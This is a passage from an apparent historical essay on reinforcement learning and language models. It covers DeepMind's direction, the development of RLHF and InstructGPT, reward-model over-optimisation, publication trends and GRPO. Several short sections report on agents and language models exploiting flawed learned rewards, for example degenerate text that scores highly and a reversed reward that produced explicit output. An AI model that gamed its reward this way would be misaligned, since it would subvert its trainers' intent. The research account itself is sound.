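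The merged laboratory's main project was Gemini, a family of models that Google first released in December 2023. The developers trained it on several kinds of data from the beginning, whereas Flamingo had added vision to an already trained language model. Albergotti (2025), in *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*, reports that the company judged text alone insufficient and accepted a slightly slower start as a result. Hassabis had accepted pretraining but still had doubts about learning from text alone. He wanted an assistant that could understand its surroundings, and he expected robots to need the same ability.

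### Hassabis's account of his mistake

Hassabis told Mallaby, in the extract published by UX Magazine, that he had misjudged two things about language. The first was how closely it is tied to the real world. He now thinks language is "more inherently grounded than we thought", and he credits the people who rate the models' answers, because they have experienced the world directly and the models learn grounding from them.

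The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. GPT-3 wasn't trained on human ratings, yet it did well on a test of practical questions about everyday objects, though some of the questions may have been in its training text. Gopher wasn't trained on ratings either, and Rae's team removed documents from its training text that closely resembled the questions in older tests, including this one. Gopher still scored 81.8%, almost the same as GPT-3. Most of this knowledge must have come from the original text. The people who wrote that text had also dropped glasses and lifted things, so Hassabis's general conclusion is sounder than the mechanism he gives for it.

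Flamingo learned to answer questions about pictures by training on images and text that people had put on the web, without interacting with the world. This bears on his example of the dog's legs, which he had thought a system could connect to the word only through such interaction. It doesn't settle whether a system can learn about weight and touch this way, because a model can correctly answer which of two objects is heavier and still be of little use in controlling a robot's grip.

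His second misjudgement was to estimate the range of human behaviour at 10^50 bits. He now concludes that people are less varied than he thought, and puts the number of possible human experiences at around ten trillion, because roughly 14 trillion words on the internet seem to capture most of them.

Fourteen trillion words hold less than 3 × 10^14 bits, even at a generous 20 bits a word, so the old figure was a very poor guide to how much text a model would need. (The web is also larger than he suggests, since 14 trillion words is closer to the size of one large training set.) But the error in that figure doesn't mean that people are less varied, because the number of things people could do is different from the number of examples a learner needs. BabyAI's agent learned to carry out most of its hardest instructions from a million demonstrations, a tiny fraction of the possibilities, because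 it could learn words and combine them.

The same may be true of language models. GPT-3 could solve most three-digit additions, even though OpenAI found very few of the test problems in its training text. Hassabis may have estimated human variety correctly but wrongly assumed that a training set had to cover it.

These two beliefs help explain why DeepMind didn't lead in language before 2020, but they explain much less about the following years. By then it was already building large models, and its difficulties were with engineering and Google's reluctance to release the models.

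### Agents and world models since the merger

In January 2026 Hassabis said he was sure that large foundation models (pretrained models such as Gemini) would be "the key component" of AGI. His only question was whether they would be enough on their own (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He leaned towards thinking that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs, for instance in planning or in learning continually after training. For continual learning, he hoped to combine foundation models with methods from AlphaZero, though he admitted that games are much easier than the real world.

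DeepMind has also returned to simulated worlds, though it no longer has to program each one by hand. A world model is a network that learns to predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis* reports that Hassabis was spending most of his research time on such models in late 2025, and that DeepMind was already using them to train robots and other agents.

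Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language* summarises a 2026 talk in which Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at the laboratory, traced the work. The first version of its Genie model learned from two-dimensional platform games, the genre of Sonic and CoinRun. The third turns a written description into a world that a user can move through for several minutes. Hadsell sees world models as an unlimited supply of training environments for agents. They could relieve the shortage of simulators that limited Universe, but someone still has to specify the task and judge whether the agent has succeeded. She complained that almost all the field's attention goes to language, when the same kind of training could work for weather, biology and robots.

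DeepMind's experience with game agents did not guarantee Google a lead in the agents that customers wanted. In 2024 Hassabis told Big Technology that DeepMind was "steeped in agents from the beginning" and expert at building systems that pursue goals. Two years later Google was behind its rivals in agents that write software. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that DeepMind engineers blamed a failure to make coding a priority. A Google spokesperson accepted that coding and agents needed improvement.

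In August 2026 Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who helped build the original Atari agent, took over running the laboratory. Kavukcuoglu has since described Gemini's development as a move "from a model to an agent", with software engineering as the most important domain. He says in Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* that the methods are still pretraining and RL.

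Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* reports that four new Gemini models had restored much of Google's standing by November. Kavukcuoglu said that AGI remained the goal and that being at the frontier was "priority zero". He acknowledged in a fuller Arabic version of the interview, Morris's *DeepMind: Our AI Models Are Developing Themselves*, that Hassabis's own priorities had moved away from frontier research on large language models.

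## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2022

DeepMind and OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) together in 2017, when both laboratories were still concentrating on games. They first tried it on Atari agents and simulated robots. Within five years, RLHF had become OpenAI's main way of turning a language model into an assistant. DeepMind also used it to train its chatbot Sparrow.

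### Learning a reward from comparisons

Many tasks have no score that a program can read. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is hard to write a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a mark for the egg, but anyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. A person can't mark every attempt, though, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Three processes ran at once:

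1. The agent acted in its environment, and a standard RL algorithm trained it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system picked pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model gives each clip a total reward r, and two totals give a probability:

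P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which works much like Elo ratings in chess. The probability that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference between their totals. It is 50% when the totals are equal, 73% for a clip that leads by 1, and 88% for a clip that leads by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability of the choices people made, using the same cross-entropy loss as a language model.

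With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary RL on eight simulated robot tasks. On Atari, after 5,500 comparisons per game, agents had improved on most of the seven games but often fell short of agents trained on the real score. In Q\*bert they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro they did better than the same kind of agent trained on the score, because an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes a car, and people gave credit for any progress towards doing so.

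The researchers also taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright each time, a behaviour for which they had no reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Human judgement was also cheap for Atari. The team estimated that computing for one game cost about $25 and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

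The method worked badly when the team collected comparisons only at the start of training. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. Its reward model had captured only part of the goal, and no later comparisons corrected it. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added recordings of expert play and beat pure imitation on seven of nine games. They too found agents exploiting errors in the learned reward.

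### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) moved the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Episodes were now very short. The model read a passage, wrote a continuation and received one reward. The reward model also started from GPT-2, because judging text requires knowledge of language.

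In one task, contractors chose the happiest of four continuations of a passage from a book, and in another they chose the most vividly descriptive. Five thousand such choices were enough to train a model whose text contractors preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

Training worked less well for summarization, even with 60,000 human choices. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Contractors preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text even better. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and contractors can check them quickly. The researchers agreed with the contractors' choices less than half the time and concluded that the contractors had not judged quality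 as the team intended.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took more care with their labellers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and collected comparisons in large batches between training runs. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The team used 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train a model with 1.3 billion weights. People preferred its summaries to the original posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate the posters' summaries. Longer summaries explained part of the gain, but not most of it. The largest model trained with feedback had 6.7 billion weights. Although it was fine-tuned only on Reddit posts, it summarised news articles almost as well as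 a model of the same size fine-tuned on news.

The next step was to go from one task to whatever customers asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 in three stages:

1. **Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts. They had written most of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, by ordinary next-token training.
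2. **Comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. A reward model with 6 billion weights learned from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. **RL.** The model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and PPO adjusted the model's weights. PPO is the policy-gradient method that OpenAI had used for Dota 2.

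In the third stage, OpenAI didn't use the reward model's score alone. It subtracted a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

- x is the prompt and y is the answer.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the model as it stood before RL, and π(y|x) is its probability now.
- β sets the strength of the penalty.

For instance, if training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. Without this penalty, a model that Ziegler and colleagues trained to sound happy produced strings of words like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which earned high predicted rewards but meant nothing. In another run, a bug reversed the reward, but training still pushed the model towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the team slept,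 the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text.

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, against 41% for GPT-3. Some of the improvement came from the demonstrations, but about 73% of the time contractors preferred the finished model to one trained on demonstrations alone. The preference figures do not measure what the model knew, and its performance on some standard language tests fell. OpenAI recovered most of that loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RL.

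InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, though over 96% of its fine-tuning data was English and very little concerned code. A few tens of thousands of prompts can't have taught it French or programming. GPT-3 already had those skills but needed careful prompting to show them, and RLHF made them easier to elicit.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with nearly the same procedure. It started from a GPT-3.5 model and had trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Developers have continued to use RLHF since then, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they still use large amounts of it on reasoning models.

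### Reward as evidence

The penalty has a second effect that is easier to see in the mathematics. Take one prompt and write π₀(y) for the probability of answer y before RL and π(y) for its probability afterwards. On average, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sums run over all possible answers. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

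Since r(y) equals β · ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / (π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π\*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting π\* into the formula for J leaves

J(π) = β·ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

The term β·ln Z doesn't depend on π. The other term is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, the old distribution with every answer reweighted by exp(reward/β).

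*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a prior belief multiplied by the strength of the evidence gives an updated belief. The model before RL is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence for each answer. The smaller β is, the stronger the evidence and the larger the update.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Before normalisation, the reward multiplies the weight of correct answers by exp(1/β).

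| β | Weight of correct answers multiplied by | Success rate under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

With β at 0.1, a model that starts with a success rate of one in a billion reaches only about 0.002%. If the starting rate is exactly zero, no reward can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

### Why the starting model mattered

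The formula gives the best policy, not a way to find it. To learn from a reward, the model has to produce an answer that earns one, and here pretraining made an enormous difference. GPT-2 uses a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With 50,000, the number of possible 20-token answers is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

so a policy that picks tokens at random finds one particular answer about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts. A billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would come to fewer than 10²⁷. A pretrained model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average.

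The comparison is somewhat exaggerated, because most questions have more than one acceptable answer. But even if 10⁵⁰ different 20-token strings were correct, the odds would be one in 10⁴⁴.

Even with partial credit, RL could not have trained a language model from a random policy. Hopper, a simulated robot, could start from random movements because one clumsy jump may look slightly more like a backflip than another, and a person can reward the difference. People would have almost no basis for preferring one string of random tokens to another. A pretrained model's answers are already fluent and mostly relevant, so people can judge which is more helpful. In text adventures, CALM had similarly used a language model to propose commands and RL to choose among them.

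In his 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, who led the work on both CALM and ReAct, divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the priors. Researchers long concentrated on the algorithm, and OpenAI then tried to supply the environments with Gym and Universe. Yao argues that the priors turned out to matter most, and that they came from language pretraining, which had nothing to do with RL.

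InstructGPT supports his view that the starting model mattered more than the algorithm or the environment. Its algorithm, PPO, dated from 2017, and its environment was very simple, with one prompt, one answer and one score. The pretrained starting model was the main thing OpenAI had lacked when it built Universe. The three parts overlap somewhat, though, because the reward normally counts as part of the environment, and InstructGPT's reward model was also a pretrained language model. Pretraining therefore supplied much of the ability to judge answers as well as to write them.

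Good priors don't fully explain RL's later success either. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* says that RL for reasoning seems to have become workable only with base models from about 2024, which fits Yao's view. But it also credits more stable training methods and clean rewards from mathematics and code.

### Over-optimised reward models

The policy π\* is optimal only for the reward it receives. If the reward model scores an answer wrongly, training uses that score just as it would a correct one. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust their reward model by training a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties. People liked the summaries more after a little optimisation but less after further training, although the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people disliked. One weakness was a bias towards longer summaries.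 When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the new version higher only 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time.

Measuring this properly takes far more human judgements than a laboratory can easily afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a reward model with 6 billion weights stand in for people. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, trained language models against those, and then checked the results with the large one. Its score, the "true" reward in this experiment, followed

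R(d) = d · (a − b·ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. The true reward rises at first and then falls. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the reward is back where it started at d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times as far. A laboratory that trains well past the peak can therefore lose everything it gained.

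Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model was barely better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model in both cases.

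In these experiments, the penalty didn't improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also reports that explicit penalties often do little more than early stopping. The penalty restrains every change that raises the reward, good or bad, because it doesn't distinguish what the reward model gets right from what it gets wrong.

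Changing the method of optimisation doesn't remove the problem. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they generated many answers without changing the language model's weights and kept the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and Gao's formula fitted those results well, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the effect depends on the amount of human data, so laboratories lack a good way to calculate how many comparisons to buy.

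### A prior that narrows the search

A strong prior makes learning possible by concentrating attempts on plausible answers, but it also means the model almost never tries unusual ones. If a model would produce a new kind of proof once in a billion attempts, a training run that samples a hundred answers per problem will almost certainly never produce it. Researchers still dispute how far RL adds abilities that the starting model lacks.

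*Reinforcement Learning With Hints* describes one remedy, a method called POPE that trains a model on hard problems by giving it part of a solution and having it search for the rest. On a set of competition mathematics problems from 2025, a model trained with POPE solved 37.8% at the first attempt, compared with 31.0% for a standard RL method. With 16 attempts per problem, the gain was smaller, from 63.8% to 67.5%. POPE also needs training problems with known solutions.

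## How research attention and researchers moved, 2018 to 2026

RLHF let RL researchers work on language models without leaving their speciality. Publication records roughly measure how far the field's attention moved, and when.

### Keywords at one conference

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It makes both accepted and rejected submissions public, so a count of its submissions doesn't depend on reviewers' decisions. Authors choose their own keywords. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview* lists the eight most common keywords for that year, and the same website has overviews for each year from 2019 to 2026. The lists count "Reinforcement Learning" and "reinforcement learning" separately, but the table combines them. It also combines every form of "large language model" or "LLM" that reached the top eight.

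| ICLR year | Submissions | RL keywords | RL share | Language-model keywords | Per 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,013 | 79 | 7.8% | None in top eight | – |
| 2019 | 1,579 | 141 | 8.9% | None in top eight | – |
| 2020 | 2,594 | 227 | 8.8% | None in top eight | – |
| 2021 | 3,014 | 206 | 6.8% | None in top eight | – |
| 2022 | 3,422 | 203 | 5.9% | None in top eight | – |
| 2023 | 4,955 | 216 | 4.4% | None in top eight | – |
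| 2024 | 7,304 | 358 | 4.9% | 396 | 5.4 |
| 2025 | 11,672 | 436 | 3.7% | 1,535 | 13.2 |
| 2026 | 19,809 | 1,200 | 6.1% | 2,949 | 14.9 |

RL's share of submissions halved between 2019 and 2023, but the number of RL papers rose by about half, mostly in the first year. From 2020 to 2023 the number hardly changed while total submissions nearly doubled, so RL's share fell because other subjects grew. The number of RL papers then doubled between 2023 and 2025, but their share fell further.

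The early decline in RL's share looks more like the field spreading out than a direct move from games to language. Authors finished their papers for the 2023 conference in autumn 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out. By then RL had already lost half its share, and no form of "large language model" had reached the top eight keywords. The top eight included representation learning, self-supervised learning and federated learning (training one model on data that stay on many separate devices).

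RL research appears to have recovered strongly in 2026, when the number of RL papers rose 2.75-fold from the year before while submissions grew by 70%. Authors had submitted the previous year's papers within weeks of the first reasoning models' release, too early for most of the papers to respond to those models. Many of the additional papers in 2026 probably apply RL to language models, but the keyword totals can't confirm this because they don't show which keywords appeared together.

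These figures are rough. The last two columns count keywords, not papers, so a paper that lists both "LLM" and "large language models" can appear more than once. If no paper used two spelled-out forms or two abbreviations, the language-model keywords cover between 10% and 15% of submissions in 2026. The counts for both subjects leave out less common spellings. The 2024 figure, for example, includes only two forms of "large language models", so some of the jump in 2025 is due to more spellings reaching the list.

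A different way of counting can also change the ranking. Criteo AI Lab merged keywords that differed by only a few letters and counted only the first keyword on each paper. In the ICLR submissions it analysed, RL was the most popular topic by a wide margin, ahead of deep learning, whereas deep learning comes first in Paper Copilot's lists for 2018 to 2021.

### Changed labels

González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, used authors' keywords to sort 53.4% of 24,445 ICLR submission abstracts from 2017 to 2024 into 45 non-overlapping classes. RL was the largest, with 1,266 papers, and separate classes for offline, multi-agent and model-based RL held another 440. The class for large language models had 538, although 802 more papers fell under older terms such as "machine translation" and "language modeling". Over the whole period, RL was the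 larger subject at this conference.

The researchers also used a program to map the abstracts, placing similar ones close together, and coloured the map by year. The map showed that large language models came to dominate language research, while the most recent trend within RL was offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without acting in its environment. Some researchers who stayed in RL were therefore adopting one of the main practical advantages of language pretraining, a dataset that stays the same as the model learns.

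RLHF papers are hard to assign to a single topic. According to the notes to González-Márquez and Kobak's *ICLR dataset* (2024), which they have since extended to 55,906 submissions, they created an "alignment" class in October 2024 and assigned it the keyword "rlhf". They also moved "bert" and "text generation" into the class for large language models. A paper that fits several classes goes into the rarest, so one tagged with both "rlhf" and "reinforcement learning" can count as alignment and not as reinforcement learning. New classes also apply to old papers, so the count for 2022 can change years later.

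### Language-model papers and their authors

In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) searched the titles and abstracts of all 418,000 computer-science and statistics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2018 and early September 2023. They found terms such as "language model", "BERT", "GPT-3" and "ChatGPT" in 16,979 papers, or 4% of the total. By the middle of 2023, the share had reached 12% of new papers.

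The proportion of papers that mentioned language models rose fastest in the category on computers and society, followed by robotics. In the category for language research, it rose from 29% before 2023 to 55% in 2023.

Movva and colleagues also checked whether the first author of each paper had written about natural language processing (NLP) before. In 2022, 41% had not, and in 2023 half had not. Among last authors, who are usually the senior researchers, the share rose from 29% to 39%. Newcomers had not been this common since 2018, when ELMo and BERT came out.

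Only some of these newcomers had changed fields. Of the 2,746 first authors in 2023 who had no earlier NLP paper, 57% (nearly 1,600 people) had published on other subjects. The rest may have been new to research. About half of the newcomers' earlier papers were in computer vision or machine learning, and newcomers had published more in robotics, security and software engineering than experienced NLP authors had. The study shows a large movement into language models, but it doesn't show how much of it came from RL, because deep RL papers usually fall within the broad machine-learning category.

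Following individual researchers would better show whether they moved from RL to language models. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) uses this method to study whether NLP researchers now publish at other conferences. It narrows 320,775 authors to 5,403 who published mainly on NLP in 2015–2020, then compares where they published before and after the end of 2020. A similar study could start with RL authors, but it would have to drop the filter that keeps only people who continued to publish on their original subject. That filter would remove everyone who had left RL completely for language models.

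### Karpathy's count of 2018

On 31 January 2018 Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, emailed Elon Musk a chart of ICLR submissions by institution. Google had 83, followed by Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT with 20 to 30 each. Karpathy thought the measure was indicative, though imperfect because not every company prioritises publishing. The chart helped persuade Musk, who within an hour wrote to OpenAI's leaders that the organisation was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

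Karpathy expanded on the argument that evening. He wrote that Google owned about a third of all research, that computing power would be necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient, and that OpenAI's funding could never reach Google's scale. He added that publishing openly might even help Google, which could copy any advance and apply it with far more hardware. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Musk agreed, and left OpenAI's board the following month.

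The chart was weak evidence for such a large conclusion. Google's 83 papers were about 8% of that year's ICLR submissions, far less than a third. More importantly, the number of papers was a poor guide to which laboratory would put its computing power into a single large model. Google had already published the transformer, and OpenAI used it for every GPT model. The copying that Karpathy feared did happen, but OpenAI got the early benefit.

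Karpathy's point about money was much better. OpenAI told Musk in March 2019 that it expected to need billions of dollars and was creating a company that could take investment, because it couldn't raise that much as a non-profit. Karpathy's one mistake on this point was thinking that only Tesla could supply the money.

Later author counts were just as misleading about where frontier work was happening. According to Paper Copilot, Google was the most common affiliation among ICLR authors every year from 2021 to 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those years but was never in the top eight.

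Companies also became more secretive as language models grew valuable. Among the language-model papers that Movva and colleagues found, the combined share from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3% before 2023 to 13.0% in 2023, and Google's own share fell from 6.7% to 3.8%. The researchers interpret this as reduced publishing across the industry. The total number of papers was rising quickly, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that these companies published fewer papers, but it does mean that counts of public papers captured less of what the leading laboratories were doing.

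### Moves inside the laboratories

OpenAI's emails show that its priorities changed gradually. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that self-play among competing agents was a "credible path" and that Dota and AlphaGo had confirmed this. By April the Dota bot had improved so sharply that some staff worried AGI would come sooner than they had thought, according to Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser who was reporting to Musk.

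Altman's update of 17 December 2018, six months after GPT-1 and two months before GPT-2, still began with games. He planned one last Dota tournament, after which OpenAI would "call model-free RL complete". (Model-free agents learn which actions to take without learning to predict how their environment will respond.) Part of the team would then try one-against-one Dota again with an agent that made such predictions. Altman listed demonstrations with a robot hand next, and only then mentioned "fast progress on language". He hoped to produce short stories and a good dialogue bot in 2019.

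OpenAI's robot-hand group solved a Rubik's Cube in October 2019. A year later OpenAI ended its robotics research and moved the team to other projects. This became public only in July 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the group, discussed it on a podcast. He said that OpenAI's methods worked extremely well where data were plentiful, and that a shortage of data had held robotics back. The company added that other approaches, including RLHF, were producing faster progress in its RL research. By its own account, then, OpenAI was continuing its RL research but moving it to a subject with more data.

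Several leading game researchers moved to language models. Schulman, the main inventor of PPO, later led much of the work behind ChatGPT. Pachocki, who helped write the training software for Dota, led the development of GPT-4 and became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024. At DeepMind, Oriol Vinyals led AlphaStar and then helped lead Gemini. He was partly returning to earlier work, having worked with Sutskever on neural translation in 2014. These careers suggest that experience with very large training runs was valuable in both fields, but a few prominent examples can't show what the typical RL researcher did.

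### Researchers who stayed with RL

Sergey Levine of Berkeley was the most prolific author at ICLR in 2019, 2020 and 2021. He then dropped out of the top eight because other authors were submitting more, though his own output hadn't slowed much. González-Márquez and Kobak count 170 submissions from Levine between 2017 and 2024 and 109 from his Berkeley colleague Pieter Abbeel, and describe both as working mostly on RL. Paper Copilot's lists account for 113 of Levine's papers from 2018 to 2022, which leaves 57 for 2017, 2023 and 2024.

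RL researchers also set up their own conference, the Reinforcement Learning Conference, which first met in Amherst, Massachusetts, in August 2024. Its organisers offered a more focused setting than the large machine-learning conferences. RL's share at ICLR was then near its low point. There were more RL papers than ever, but they were a small part of a huge programme.

Sutton has been the most outspoken of those who stayed. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people say and have no real goal in the world, so nothing that happens to them can show whether they acted well. He regards them as the wrong foundation for agents that learn from experience. He has spent his career working on such agents, so he is not neutral, but his view shows that at least some leading researchers remained unconvinced despite the success of language models.

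Investors have since become interested in that alternative. Besides Sutton's Oak Lab, the new companies include Ineffable Intelligence, which is based in London and aims to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience. Its founder is David Silver, whose departure from DeepMind became public in January 2026. Periodic Labs, which Liam Fedus of OpenAI and Ekin Dogus Cubuk of DeepMind started in 2025, wants to use the results of physical experiments as rewards. All three companies consider RL important, but Periodic Labs builds on language models, while Silver and Sutton want to depend much less on human text.

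### Explanations other than scientific merit

Researchers may have moved to language models because the models made money. ChatGPT came too late to explain RL's declining share at ICLR up to 2023, or the end of OpenAI's robotics research in 2020. But OpenAI already had investors and began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, so the prospect of revenue could have influenced its managers much earlier than it influenced academics. After 2022 the motives are harder to separate, because ChatGPT showed both that language models could sell and that they were useful, and either would have attracted people.

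The price of compute affected laboratories and universities differently. Language models were an expensive choice for OpenAI, since GPT-3 took even more training compute than OpenAI Five. Expense also made it harder for laboratories to support several large programmes at once, which was one reason Google merged DeepMind with Brain. For a university group, however, studying a finished model is far cheaper than training one. Consistent with this, Movva and colleagues found that academic papers on language models outnumbered industry papers by 2.3 to 1 before 2023 and by 3.3 to 1 in 2023, and that newcomers tended to apply the models to problems in their home fields. Once someone had paid to train useful language models, their low cost to users probably helped them spread quickly.

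Imitation is the hardest explanation to test. DeepMind began work on Gopher soon after GPT-3, and that timing would fit either copying a rival or responding sensibly to a strong new result. The surge of RL papers at ICLR in 2026 is ambiguous in the same way, because reasoning models gave researchers both a successful example to copy and good evidence that RL on language models worked.

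## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, 2024 to 2026

The reasoning models that drew many researchers back to RL learned from a simpler reward than RLHF uses. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, chose such checks for its first reasoning model because it had seen language models exploit reward models during long training runs. But RLVR works only on tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

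### Eight attempts at one problem

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give an example of a competition problem that comes down to finding the one positive integer n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. (The answer is 12, since 12⁴ + 289 = 145².) With groups of eight attempts, one round of training on this problem would go as follows:

1. **Sampling.** The model writes eight solutions, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that they differ.
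2. **Checking.** A program reads the final answer of each solution and gives a reward of 1 for 12 and 0 for anything else. Suppose two solutions are right.
3. **Comparing.** Each solution gets an advantage, A = (r − mean) / std, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a right solution gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.
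4. **Updating.** Training makes the tokens of the two right solutions more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek's researchers designed it as a version of PPO that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

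Eight solutions give only a rough estimate of what works, so GRPO also limits how far one group can move the model. It maximises the average over the group of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

- ρ is the solution's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. (Many versions apply this to each token separately.)
- The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
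- β·KL is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as in RLHF.

With ε at 0.2, a right solution in the example contributes 1.73 at first, when ρ is 1, and at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. Once training has made the solution 20% more likely, its contribution stops growing until the model writes a new group.

The size of the push depends on how many of the eight solutions are right:

| Right solutions out of 8 | Advantage of a right one | Advantage of a wrong one |
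|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | No signal | No signal |

GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. Karpathy's complaint about crude credit assignment also applies to GRPO, which gives every step of a solution the same advantage.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the model learned through RL to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one fails. Its accuracy on AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematics students, rose smoothly both with more RL and with more time to think before answering. OpenAI did not describe its algorithm and showed users only summaries of the chains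 of thought.

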